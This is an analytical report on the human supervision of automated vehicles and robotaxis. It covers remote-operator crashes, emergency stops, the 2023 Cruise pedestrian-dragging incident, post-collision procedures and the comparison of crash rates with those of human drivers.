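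The remote agent in Austin gave the wrong answer two months after that update. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update, and in November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The Austin case shows that a remote agent can cause a violation, but regulators have not published how many of the later incidents involved one.

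### Tesla's crashes during remote driving

Tesla lets its staff drive robotaxis remotely at up to 10 mph, and these remote drivers had crashed at least five times by September 2026. Tesla kept the descriptions in its federal crash reports confidential until May 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *FULL CONTEXT*, published the first 17 descriptions, which include two crashes during remote driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reported a third, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, reported two more.

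| Date and place | What the remote operator was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Turning left across the street after the car would not go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph (13 km/h) |
| January 2026, Austin | Driving straight on after a request for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph (14 km/h) |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting the car out of a dead-end road, over a grassy slope | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph (3 km/h) |
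| August 2026, Dallas | Squeezing between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) |
| August 2026, Austin | Driving down an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph (2 km/h) |

None of these crashes hurt anyone, and the damage seems to have been minor. In January, for example, the barricade scraped a wing and a tyre. The low speed limited the consequences, but in each case a person steered the car into something while the automated driving system was not driving.

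The harm was small partly because of what the cars hit. By the American injury formula, an average adult hit at 9 mph has a 4% to 5% chance of serious injury, but a small child near a wheel could be in much greater danger.

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash data ended in a collision, but this is inevitable because takeovers that end without a crash do not produce crash reports. Tesla does not publish how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The available data are consistent with about one crash in every 30 takeovers if staff took over ten times a month during the 15 months from July 2025 to September 2026, or about one in 3,000 if they took over 1,000 times a month.

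*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, has the newest count and still lists five crashes during remote driving among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 include none. We would expect this if these companies' remote staff only give advice, so the reports don't show that their staff would drive better than Tesla's.

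Remote operators also tend to take over in difficult places. A car stopped between a concrete mixer and an SUV is harder to move than one on an open road, and the software had already failed to get through. The software also hits fixed objects when no human is intervening. In the reports Alvarez published, it reversed into an electrical pole at 1 mph and drove into a metal chain at 6 mph. A fair comparison would give people and software the same awkward manoeuvres.

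In the fence and barricade crashes, Tesla also had a safety monitor in the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitors were behind the wheel. If so, they could have braked but did not prevent the collisions. They may have assumed the remote operator had seen the obstacle, or they may not have known which way the car was about to turn. When two people supervise the same vehicle, they need to agree in advance who will brake.

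### Speed caps and obstacle braking

A remote operator needs to see far enough ahead to stop, and a lower speed cap shortens that distance. Suppose the operator takes one second to react, the link adds half a second, and the brakes slow the car at 4 m/s². The car then needs 9.2 metres to stop from 10 mph and 1.4 metres from 2 mph. The fence and barricade crashes happened close to Tesla's cap, which seems too high for driving around obstacles in a tight space.

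Even at 2 mph, the operator has to know what is within 1.4 metres of the car. Cameras may not show a stump hidden in grass or the last few centimetres beside a parked SUV. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car uses fixed steering angles, which prevent an operator from swerving across a street but also make the tool useless in some places where cars get stuck.

Obstacle braking could catch several of these mistakes if it stayed on while a person was driving. A fence, a barricade and a dumpster are all large enough for sensors to detect. The narratives of the fence and barricade crashes do not record whether the cars' automatic braking was active.

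But if the car in Dallas stopped because it calculated that the gap was too narrow, obstacle braking could keep the operator from moving it at all. Designers could let the car pass closer to objects at walking pace or less, but never let the operator switch off braking for something directly in its path. If the car still can't get through, someone has to go there, which takes longer but lets them see the gap from beside the car.

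### Falls and injuries from emergency stops

A stop command can injure passengers if the vehicle brakes hard, even at low speed. In February 2020, a passenger fell from her seat when an EasyMile shuttle travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) braked hard in Columbus, Ohio. She sought medical attention, according to Smart Columbus' *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024). Inside Unmanned Systems' *EasyMile Autonomous Shuttle Operations Paused in U.S. After Minor Incident in Ohio* reports that the shuttle had just left a pick-up point and had a safety operator on board.

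The operator did not order the stop. Smart Columbus (2020) traced it to a slight steering deviation, which broke one of the shuttle's built-in safety rules and triggered the brakes. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2020), EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and said underground trains and trams sometimes brake harder.

Hard braking might make a passenger fall at that speed. Suppose the shuttle braked at 4 m/s² and friction with the seat could slow a passenger at only 3 m/s². If she didn't brace herself, she would slide about 40 centimetres, roughly the depth of a seat. If the shuttle braked at 2 m/s², she wouldn't slide at all, and the shuttle would need only 1.3 metres more to stop. The shuttle's actual braking rate is unpublished, and people normally brace with their feet. Still, if nobody was in the way, a gentler stop would probably have dealt with a slight steering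 fault just as well.

EasyMile adjusted its safety rules to trigger fewer sudden stops. Its plan for returning to service also included seat belts, warnings to passengers, more operator training and a different manual remote control. Columbus operators learned to recognise conditions that could make the shuttle brake suddenly and to adjust for them. This lets the supervisor prevent harm from the vehicle's own stops, for example by slowing down before a rough stretch of road. But Smart Columbus warned that the changes would not prevent every sudden stop.

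*Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries, including sprains and whiplash, to people testing Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025. Most were caused by sudden braking and swerving. The figure comes from federal workplace data obtained by the news site TechCrunch. In one case, a Waymo car unexpectedly reversed and its steering wheel caught a test driver's hand, bending it until he heard a crack. Supervisors who keep their hands near the wheel can respond faster, but they also risk this kind of injury.

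Not all of these stops were mistakes. One test driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path. The stop may have saved a child from a much worse injury. The data don't include the number of hard stops, their speeds or the reasons for them, so we can't tell how often emergency braking does more harm than good.

Suppose, for illustration, that one needless emergency stop in 1,000 seriously injures a passenger. By the American formula, preventing an unbraked collision with an adult at 25 km/h avoids 0.11 serious injuries on average, about as many as 110 needless stops would cause. At 10 km/h the collision is less dangerous, so about 30 needless stops would offset the benefit of preventing it. Needless stops at 10 km/h may also injure fewer passengers, so an operator would have to measure the risk from stopping at each speed.

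Supervisors therefore need a gentler stop command as well as the emergency one, for a warning light, an unusual noise or a passenger who wants to get off. A supervisor choosing between two buttons may lose time or press the wrong one, so the emergency control should be larger and easier to reach. Seat belts help seated passengers in both kinds of stop, but not standing passengers.

### Stopping where it blocks others

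Even a gentle stop can cause harm if the vehicle ends up in the wrong place. Tandon and colleagues describe a robotaxi that stopped near the scene of a 2026 shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The robotaxi blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it out of the way by hand. Tandon and colleagues do not report that the delay harmed any of the victims, but moving the robotaxi took responders away from urgent work.

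Several vehicles can also stop at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In 2024, robotaxis in Austin pulled over as a precaution during severe weather, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

Tandon and colleagues drew their cases from news reports, public hearings and official documents, which tend to cover dramatic failures, so the cases can't show how often a stop causes an obstruction. They also don't report that supervisors ordered these stops. But a supervisor who presses a stop button creates the same obstruction if the vehicle then can't move.

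After an emergency stop, the person in charge should therefore decide where the vehicle should wait. If it is blocking an ambulance, it needs to move a short distance at very low speed, controlled by its own software, a remote operator or someone beside it. The person in charge first has to make sure nobody is underneath, because a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over after a collision.

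Responders also need to know that a stopped vehicle will stay still. Tandon and colleagues mention a driverless car that San Francisco police pulled over in 2022 because its headlights were off. The car moved forward after the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. Nobody was hurt, but it could have injured someone standing in front of it.

### Slow vehicles and risky overtaking

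A slow vehicle can endanger people without completely blocking the road. Two automated shuttles in Rochester, Minnesota, had a top speed of about 11 mph (18 km/h), and other drivers followed and overtook them aggressively enough to prompt a study. For *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle* (2024), Morris, Craig and colleagues observed traffic around the shuttles on 27 days, compared it with traffic around ordinary vehicles, and tested drivers' reactions in simulations.

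Drivers were more likely to overtake near the shuttles, including at pedestrian crossings. A shuttle that stops for a pedestrian can hide them from a driver coming up behind. If that driver pulls out to pass, the pedestrian may step into the car's path. Morris and colleagues attribute the overtaking to the shuttles' very low speed, the queues behind them and signals that drivers didn't understand. They measured risky behaviour, not collisions, so the size of the increase in crash risk is unknown.

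The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Configure Automated Shuttle Speed and Signaling Systems to Improve Shuttle interactions* (2025) reports that the shuttle used its hazard lights when it was stopped manually to let pedestrians cross, and that drivers found this confusing. Some drivers could easily think that a shuttle with flashing hazard lights has broken down and that they should go round it, which could lead them to hit the pedestrian the attendant stopped to protect.

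The collision would also be more severe than one with the shuttle. By the American formula, the shuttle at 11 mph has about a 6% chance of seriously injuring an average adult if it hits them, while a car overtaking it at 50 km/h has a 55% chance. This complicates the case for running vehicles as slowly as possible, because a low speed makes the shuttle less dangerous but may encourage other people to drive more dangerously around it.

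The U.S. Department of Transportation suggests running shuttles closer to the speed of surrounding traffic or keeping them off busy roads. On a street with many pedestrians, moving the shuttle to a quieter route seems better, because raising its speed from 18 km/h (11 mph) to 25 km/h would nearly double its own risk of causing serious injury. The department also suggests replacing the hazard lights with ordinary brake lights, a turn signal or a screen that tells drivers someone is crossing. So a supervisor's control for stopping to give way should not switch on the hazard lights automatically, the way the emergency button on the Las Vegas shuttle did.

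## Limiting harm after the first contact

The worst injury in a collision may come after the first impact. The vehicle may still be moving, or about to move again, with someone on the ground in front of it or underneath. A supervisor who was too late to prevent the collision may still be able to prevent further injury.

The most urgent task is to keep the vehicle still. Someone then has to look underneath it. An attendant can get out to check, but should press the emergency stop first so the vehicle can't drive off while they are crouched beside it. A remote supervisor depends on cameras, which mostly face outwards and may not show the ground next to the wheels.

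If a person is trapped under the vehicle, waiting for a fire crew to lift it is usually safer than driving it off them. Moving it even half a metre could drag the person or roll a second wheel over them. That risk might be worth taking to escape a fire, but not to clear a traffic jam.

Other drivers also need a warning. Either kind of supervisor may be able to switch on the hazard lights, and an attendant can wave traffic past from the pavement. Whoever calls the emergency services should give the exact location and say whether anyone is trapped, so that the dispatcher sends a crew with lifting equipment. If there is smoke, passengers need to get out quickly.

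The last task is to decide whether to halt the rest of the fleet if the software caused the harm, since the other vehicles run the same software. This task has no equivalent when a human driver crashes.

### The San Francisco collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The fullest account is in a filing that Cruise (2024) made to a California regulator. It contains two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with officials, and the other a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two into a single timeline.

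A human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian first, at about 22 mph (35 km/h), while she was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only by requesting braking by the time she landed. It requested braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

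| Time after contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi detects a collision but places it on the side of the car instead of the front |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| By 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona have connected to the car's video and sound |
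| 5.8 s | The car detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins its own stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, having reached up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact from the pedestrian's last tracked position. Just before contact, the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It classed the collision as a less severe side impact and made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

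The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end, but it kept going because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified them as part of a person.

The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. Without that mismatch, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to stop. Koopman has no doubt that being dragged made the woman's injuries much worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it may have caused further injury.

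### What the remote staff were able to do

It is unclear whether Cruise's remote advisers could have stopped the car while it was moving. According to Gizmodo, the company said that the advisers gave its cars "wayfinding intel" but did not control them, and that each adviser typically covered 15 to 20 cars. The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Robotaxi Workaround Has First Responders Moving Wayward Autonomous Cars* reported instead that advisers could take remote control to move a car somewhere safe. Even if that is right, advisers who could move a stranded car may not have been able to stop one that was already moving.

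The DMV later asked Cruise for video up to the moment police told the remote assistant to "disable the autonomous technology". This suggests that staff could disable a car that was already stationary. Cruise told officials that its staff were connected while the car was moving, but that the car had moved on its own. Their first input came after it had stopped.

Many remote staff still can't brake a vehicle directly, and Aurora says it designed its trucks to make remote braking impossible. Part of the reason is security, since a hacker could also use a remote brake. California's 2026 rules now require remote staff to be able to immobilise a vehicle.

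### Would a remote stop have helped?

Suppose that Cruise's staff did have a stop command, that a supervisor needs one second to decide, and that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 4 m/s². Cruise did not publish its link delay, so assume 0.3 seconds in total, as for Waymo's American staff. Assume also that the car sped up evenly until 5.8 seconds after contact and then slowed evenly to a stop.

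| Supervisor | Brakes act | Length of drag |
|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | 5.8 s (the car's own response) | 6.1 m |
| Remote, connected 5 s after contact | 6.6 s | About 5 m |
| Remote, connected 3 s after contact | 4.6 s | About 2 m |
| Remote, already watching at contact | 1.6 s | None |
| On board | 1.3 s | None |

If an agent had connected after five seconds and ordered a stop, the brakes would have acted on the command 0.8 seconds after the car's own response began. The command could still have shortened the drag by about a metre, because the car took three seconds to stop by itself. Exponent calls the car's own response an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise's definition of this degraded state describes a gradual stop.

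The distances are rough because they are based on an even rise and fall in speed, which would have taken the car to only about 4 mph. The real car reached 7.7 mph. One second is also optimistic for an agent who has just connected and has to work out that a person is under the car. If the agent took three seconds, the brakes would act 8.6 seconds after contact, when the car had almost stopped.

A supervisor who was already watching has a much easier task. The impact is a warning, and the car is braking when it happens, so they only have to keep it from moving again. Even if an on-board supervisor took two seconds to decide, the car would have moved only a few centimetres before the brakes acted. This supports Koopman's view that a supervisor in the car could have prevented the drag. But the stop command has to hold the car in place, because if it only slows a car that is already stopping,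 the software may start the car moving again a moment later.

Cruise later resumed some driverless testing in Houston with safety staff in the front passenger seat, who had controls to stop the car at any time (Fortune, 2024). That arrangement would suit this kind of failure well, because the person doesn't need to steer.

### Requiring human clearance before moving

If a car must wait for a person's permission before moving again after a collision, remote staff don't have to connect in time to stop it. In San Francisco, such a rule would have kept the car where it first stopped and prevented the drag, whether the remote staff connected five seconds or five minutes later.

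The rule would also have worked despite the other errors, because the car had correctly detected a collision even though it located the impact wrongly, lost track of the pedestrian and used a faulty map. Koopman argues that a vehicle should wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. He also says that no vehicle should move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath.

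Cruise fixed its collision detection software instead, and said a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. The update deals with the known fault, in which a car hits a person low on the ground. A clearance rule would also cover faults that engineers have not yet found.

The main objection to waiting is that a stationary car blocks traffic and another vehicle may run into it. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. But collisions with pedestrians are much rarer than ordinary breakdowns and navigation problems. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation of Cruise, lists five such collisions in the company's data. Waiting a few minutes after each would have caused very little congestion. If cars also waited after other collisions, such as clipping a parked van's mirror, they would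 stop more often, but agents could clear many of those cases quickly.

In places too dangerous for a long wait, such as a railway crossing, the agent should get priority in the queue and a direct line to the emergency services. The car should not start moving just because nobody has answered, since a collision that traps someone may also break the link.

A clearance rule also cannot help if the vehicle doesn't detect the contact. A child who slips under a slow shuttle from the side may barely register on its sensors. An attendant might hear a cry or feel a bump, and people nearby might shout, so passengers and bystanders also need a way to stop the vehicle.

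The person giving clearance can be wrong, as the agent was when a Waymo car in Austin sent a query about a school bus. Once a car has hit someone, an agent should therefore clear it to move only after seeing that person safely away from the car. If nobody is in view, the person may well be underneath. In San Francisco, an agent who saw an empty road on the front camera might have concluded that it was safe to go.

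### The Santa Monica collision

The Waymo robotaxi that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 behaved very differently after contact. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports preliminary findings, based on video, that the car struck the nine-year-old girl near its right headlight and that she fell, then walked to the kerb.

The robotaxi stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb further up the street. It was still there when the police arrived, and Waymo says it stayed until they allowed it to leave.

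The car stopped, a person called for help, and only then did the car move, which was the right order. But this case was easier than the Cruise one. The robotaxi had slowed from 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact, whereas the Cruise car had slowed by only half a mile per hour. The child had also walked away from the car, so an agent could see that she was no longer in its path. The collision therefore doesn't show how well Waymo's procedure would work with someone trapped underneath.

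The NTSB has not reported how long the agent took to call or whether the car's software would have let it move without the agent's directions. If the software required permission, Waymo already had something like a clearance rule. Otherwise, the good outcome depended partly on the car happening to wait.

Calling 911 was sensible even though the child got up. First responders who examined her reported no injuries, but Waymo later told the vehicle safety regulator that she had minor ones, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). People can be hurt without knowing it at first, and an agent watching through a camera cannot rule that out.

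The regulator is also examining what the car did after impact, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The regulator asked Waymo when the car requested remote help, how long the link delay was, whether anyone verified the collision and whether the company grounded any vehicles. The answers would help to judge the procedure, but they are redacted in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

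Waymo has a specialist team in the United States for collisions. Axios reports that its members deal with the police and arrange towing, and Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only they could move a stopped vehicle themselves. Specialists will probably make fewer mistakes in an unfamiliar emergency. But if an ordinary agent answers first, handing over the case takes time, so that agent should at least be able to hold the car still and call an ambulance.

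### A post-collision procedure

The two collisions suggest the following procedure for a vehicle with remote supervision. An attendant can do some of the steps faster but may be injured or busy with passengers, so the remote staff should be ready to do every step that doesn't require being at the vehicle.

| Step | How it can fail | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the vehicle still | The software misjudges the type of collision | Apply the hold to every detected contact |
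| Look for the person | Video arrives late or the agent watches the wrong camera | Connect automatically and open the camera nearest the impact first |
| Call for help | Everyone assumes that someone else has called | Make the first agent responsible for the call |
| Make the vehicle safe for rescuers | The agent can only give advice | Give the agent a command that disables the motor |
| Clear the vehicle to move | The agent cannot see the person it hit | Refuse clearance until someone has found them |
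| Report what happened | The agent's account doesn't reach the managers | Have the agent speak directly to whoever leads the response |
| Decide about the fleet | Managers wait until they are sure of the cause | Restrict the suspect manoeuvre in the meantime |

Cruise's staff received video of the collision that was either incomplete or late. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent remote staff a three-second clip of it. A 14-second version followed about three minutes later, but it ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the company's system did not notify anyone until it had uploaded the rest of the car's data at 6:28 a.m. By then, an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had probably moved with the pedestrian underneath.

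Even the full video was easy to misread because it showed nine camera views at once and the dragging was visible in only one. A Cruise vice-president who showed it to the San Francisco mayor's office noticed that the car had moved again but not that it was dragging someone. An agent with a few seconds to decide could miss the same thing, so the order of the views matters.

Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although the remote staff knew that the car had hit a person. A bystander called within about two minutes, and responders arrived within eight. They spoke to the remote staff through the car and asked them to keep it where it was while they freed the pedestrian. A crash at night on an empty industrial estate might have had no bystander to call for help.

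The people with the best information also had little influence on the company's response. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one remote agent said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Cruise interviewed them more than a week after the collision, and Quinn Emanuel could not speak to either agent to confirm the notes.

A contractor photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had travelled after the impact. The contractor was told to bring the phone to Cruise's offices instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel, apparently to protect the pedestrian's privacy. Cruise first rated the collision as minor and took two hours to raise the rating to the most serious level.

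A single call between the remote agents and the managers that night could have revealed many hours earlier that the vehicle had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise might then have acted sooner to protect other people from the same fault, though the call would not have helped the pedestrian.

### Halting other vehicles with the same fault

On the afternoon after the collision, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify grounding it, given its overall safety record. The chief executive reportedly called the collision an "edge case".

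Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury about once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, if the fleet had driven another million miles before the fix, the chance of at least one such collision would have been between 1% and about 10%. Cruise did not complete this estimate until 26 October, the day it paused its driverless cars nationwide.

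The choice on 3 October was harder than it looks now, because nobody yet knew how often the fault might recur, and grounding the fleet would have sent some passengers to human drivers, who also crash. But Cruise could have kept the fleet in service while engineers looked for the cause if it had set every car to stay where it stopped after a collision until a person cleared it. The cars could carry passengers without the ability to pull over after a collision.

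Regulators can also halt a fleet when a company doesn't, but only if they know what happened. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise tried to show officials the full video on 3 October, but a poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing the drag, and in several meetings nobody from the company mentioned it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead officials. But it did not interview any officials, and it recorded second-hand accounts that a Cruise employee was relieved that the DMV had not noticed the drag.

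Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator also left out the drag. The DMV said it had learned of the drag from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, three weeks after its first meeting with the company. Until then, Cruise's driverless cars stayed in service, still running software that could make them pull over with someone underneath.

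## Comparing error rates and testing whether supervision helps

Cruise's managers kept their fleet on the road after the San Francisco collision partly because of its overall safety record. Nobody can tell from such a record how much a supervisor contributed, or how much a better supervisor could have. Four rates are involved, and people often confuse them.

| Rate | What it measures | What it leaves out |
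|---|---|---|
| Crashes of ordinary drivers | How people drive now, including drunk and distracted people | How well an attentive person would drive |
| Crashes of unsupervised automated vehicles | The system's failures, plus other people's mistakes | What a watcher would have prevented |
| Crashes of supervised automated vehicles | What remains after supervisors have prevented some crashes and caused others | What the system would do alone |
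| Supervisors' misses and harmful interventions | The supervisors' own errors | How often the system gives them something to miss |

We can't tell from these figures whether a supervisor who misses 30% of failures is safer than a driver who crashes once in 250,000 miles, because the first is a share of dangerous moments and the second is a rate per mile.

### The latest crash figures

Waymo publishes the most data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver on surface streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed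 paper that covered the first 56.7 million miles.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently checked Waymo's record for IIHS. They read the federal reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

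| Fleet | Distance and roads | What counts as a crash | Crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless, to June 2026 | 271.3 million miles, surface streets | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Waymo, driverless, to June 2026 | The same | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 | 50 million miles, surface streets | Worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 |
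| Tesla, with monitors, first eight months | About 0.8 million miles, Austin | Any crash in the federal reports | 17.5 | No matching figure |
| Tesla, driverless, January to September 2026 | Nearly 2 million miles | Any crash in the federal reports | About 12 | No matching figure |

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's figure reflects the dense streets where its cars drive and corrects for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and has no such correction. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than the 95% intervals suggest.

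Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the period when the cars carried human monitors. Fortune (2026) divided those 14 crashes by an estimated 800,000 miles and put the crash rate at up to eight times the human one, assuming that an average American crashes every 500,000 miles. That figure seems to be based on the number of crashes rather than the number of vehicles involved. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. This works out to one crash about every 540,000 miles, but an individual driver was in a crash about every 300,000 miles. Using the second figure reduces the ratio from about eight to about five.

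Many of the 14 crashes may also have been too minor for a human driver to report. If 22% were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla's rate would be about 3.9 crashes per million miles, close to the human figure. The true share is probably higher, because the federal regulator raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, the month Tesla's service began. So the monitored cars may have crashed between about one and four times as often as human drivers.

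In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI claimed that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts six driverless crashes in the federal reports for May and June, and 24 by the end of September. Both could be true, since "notable" has no agreed meaning.

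The federal category can also be too broad. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a Dallas case in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at 29 mph (47 km/h) and a rider later said they had sought medical care. It is recorded as a collision with a fixed object, with a minor injury and hospitalisation.

Tesla's newer Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026), but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. The same problem affects most of the industry because companies have to report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

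No published crash rate for low-speed shuttles appears to be worth comparing with other rates. The Navya shuttle in Las Vegas ran for 1,515 hours. If it averaged 8 mph, like the shuttle in Arlington, it covered about 12,000 miles. If its collision with the truck was its only one, the rate was about 80 per million miles. Because that estimate rests on a single event, its 95% interval runs from 2 to 460, which includes both the human rate of about 4 and a rate 100 times higher.

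### Under-reporting and fault

About a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes in the United States are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises its human benchmark for injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct its benchmark for serious injuries, which people are more likely to report.

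Measured human crash rates are much higher when they include every minor collision. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes a University of Michigan estimate that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco crash once every 15,414 miles, or 65 times per million miles. That is 27 times the police-reported rate in the IIHS study for the surrounding area. Chen and Shladover think the estimate may be too high because the Michigan researchers may have counted some crashes twice. Even so, a company could make the same fleet look excellent or terrible by choosing which of these human rates to compare it with.

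Towing is an unreliable sign of severity too. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 after which only the other vehicle did. The automated vehicle is usually the one hit, often while stationary, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Operators tow a car that can't resume automated driving, even if the damage is slight.

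Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to sort them and compared its results with other fields in the reports. For 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the operators' descriptions.

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, which it regards as a legal question. That is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on road safety, but a supervisor can influence only some of these crashes. In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the car had already stopped, so a stop command would not have helped. In another 28, it was moving at 24 mph (39 km/h) or less. The Waymo car was the striking vehicle in only 11 of the 64. Most of a supervisor's chances to prevent a crash with a stop button would have been among those 11, while extra stops might have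 added to the 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver rear-ended the car.

An attendant also adds a person who could be hurt in a crash, so a fair account of supervision has to include injuries to attendants. Almost half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, and Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in injury rates between driverless and human crashes.

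### Supervised fleets

Suppose one system makes 100 mistakes that would each cause a crash, and its supervisors prevent 95 of those crashes. Another system makes five such mistakes and has no supervisors. Both record five crashes, but the first would have had 100 without its supervisors.

Chen and Shladover compared fleets within San Francisco, excluding freeways. Supervised automated vehicles crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often and Cruise's more often, though the samples were too small to show which was safer. Good software that needed little help from supervisors could have produced the supervised result, but so could poor software that needed a lot. The supervised data also cover several companies, mostly in an earlier period than the driverless results.

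Tesla's figures show how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Its monitored cars had 17.5 reported crashes per million miles and its driverless ones about 12, but this difference doesn't show that the monitors increased crashes. Tesla removed the monitors after months of software changes, and it also expanded to other cities. The mileage for the monitored cars is also an estimate.

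The IIHS study offers weak evidence that supervisors prevent some collisions. Among crashes worth reporting to the police, the automated vehicle was the striking one in 17 of 105 driverless cases, but in only one of 41 with a driver on board. We would expect this if test drivers brake when the system is about to hit something. However, another 12 crashes involved both a driver and a remote operator, and the automated vehicle was the striking one in three of those. Including them brings the total with a driver to four of 53, and chance could explain the remaining difference. These shares also don't measure how often either group crashes per mile.

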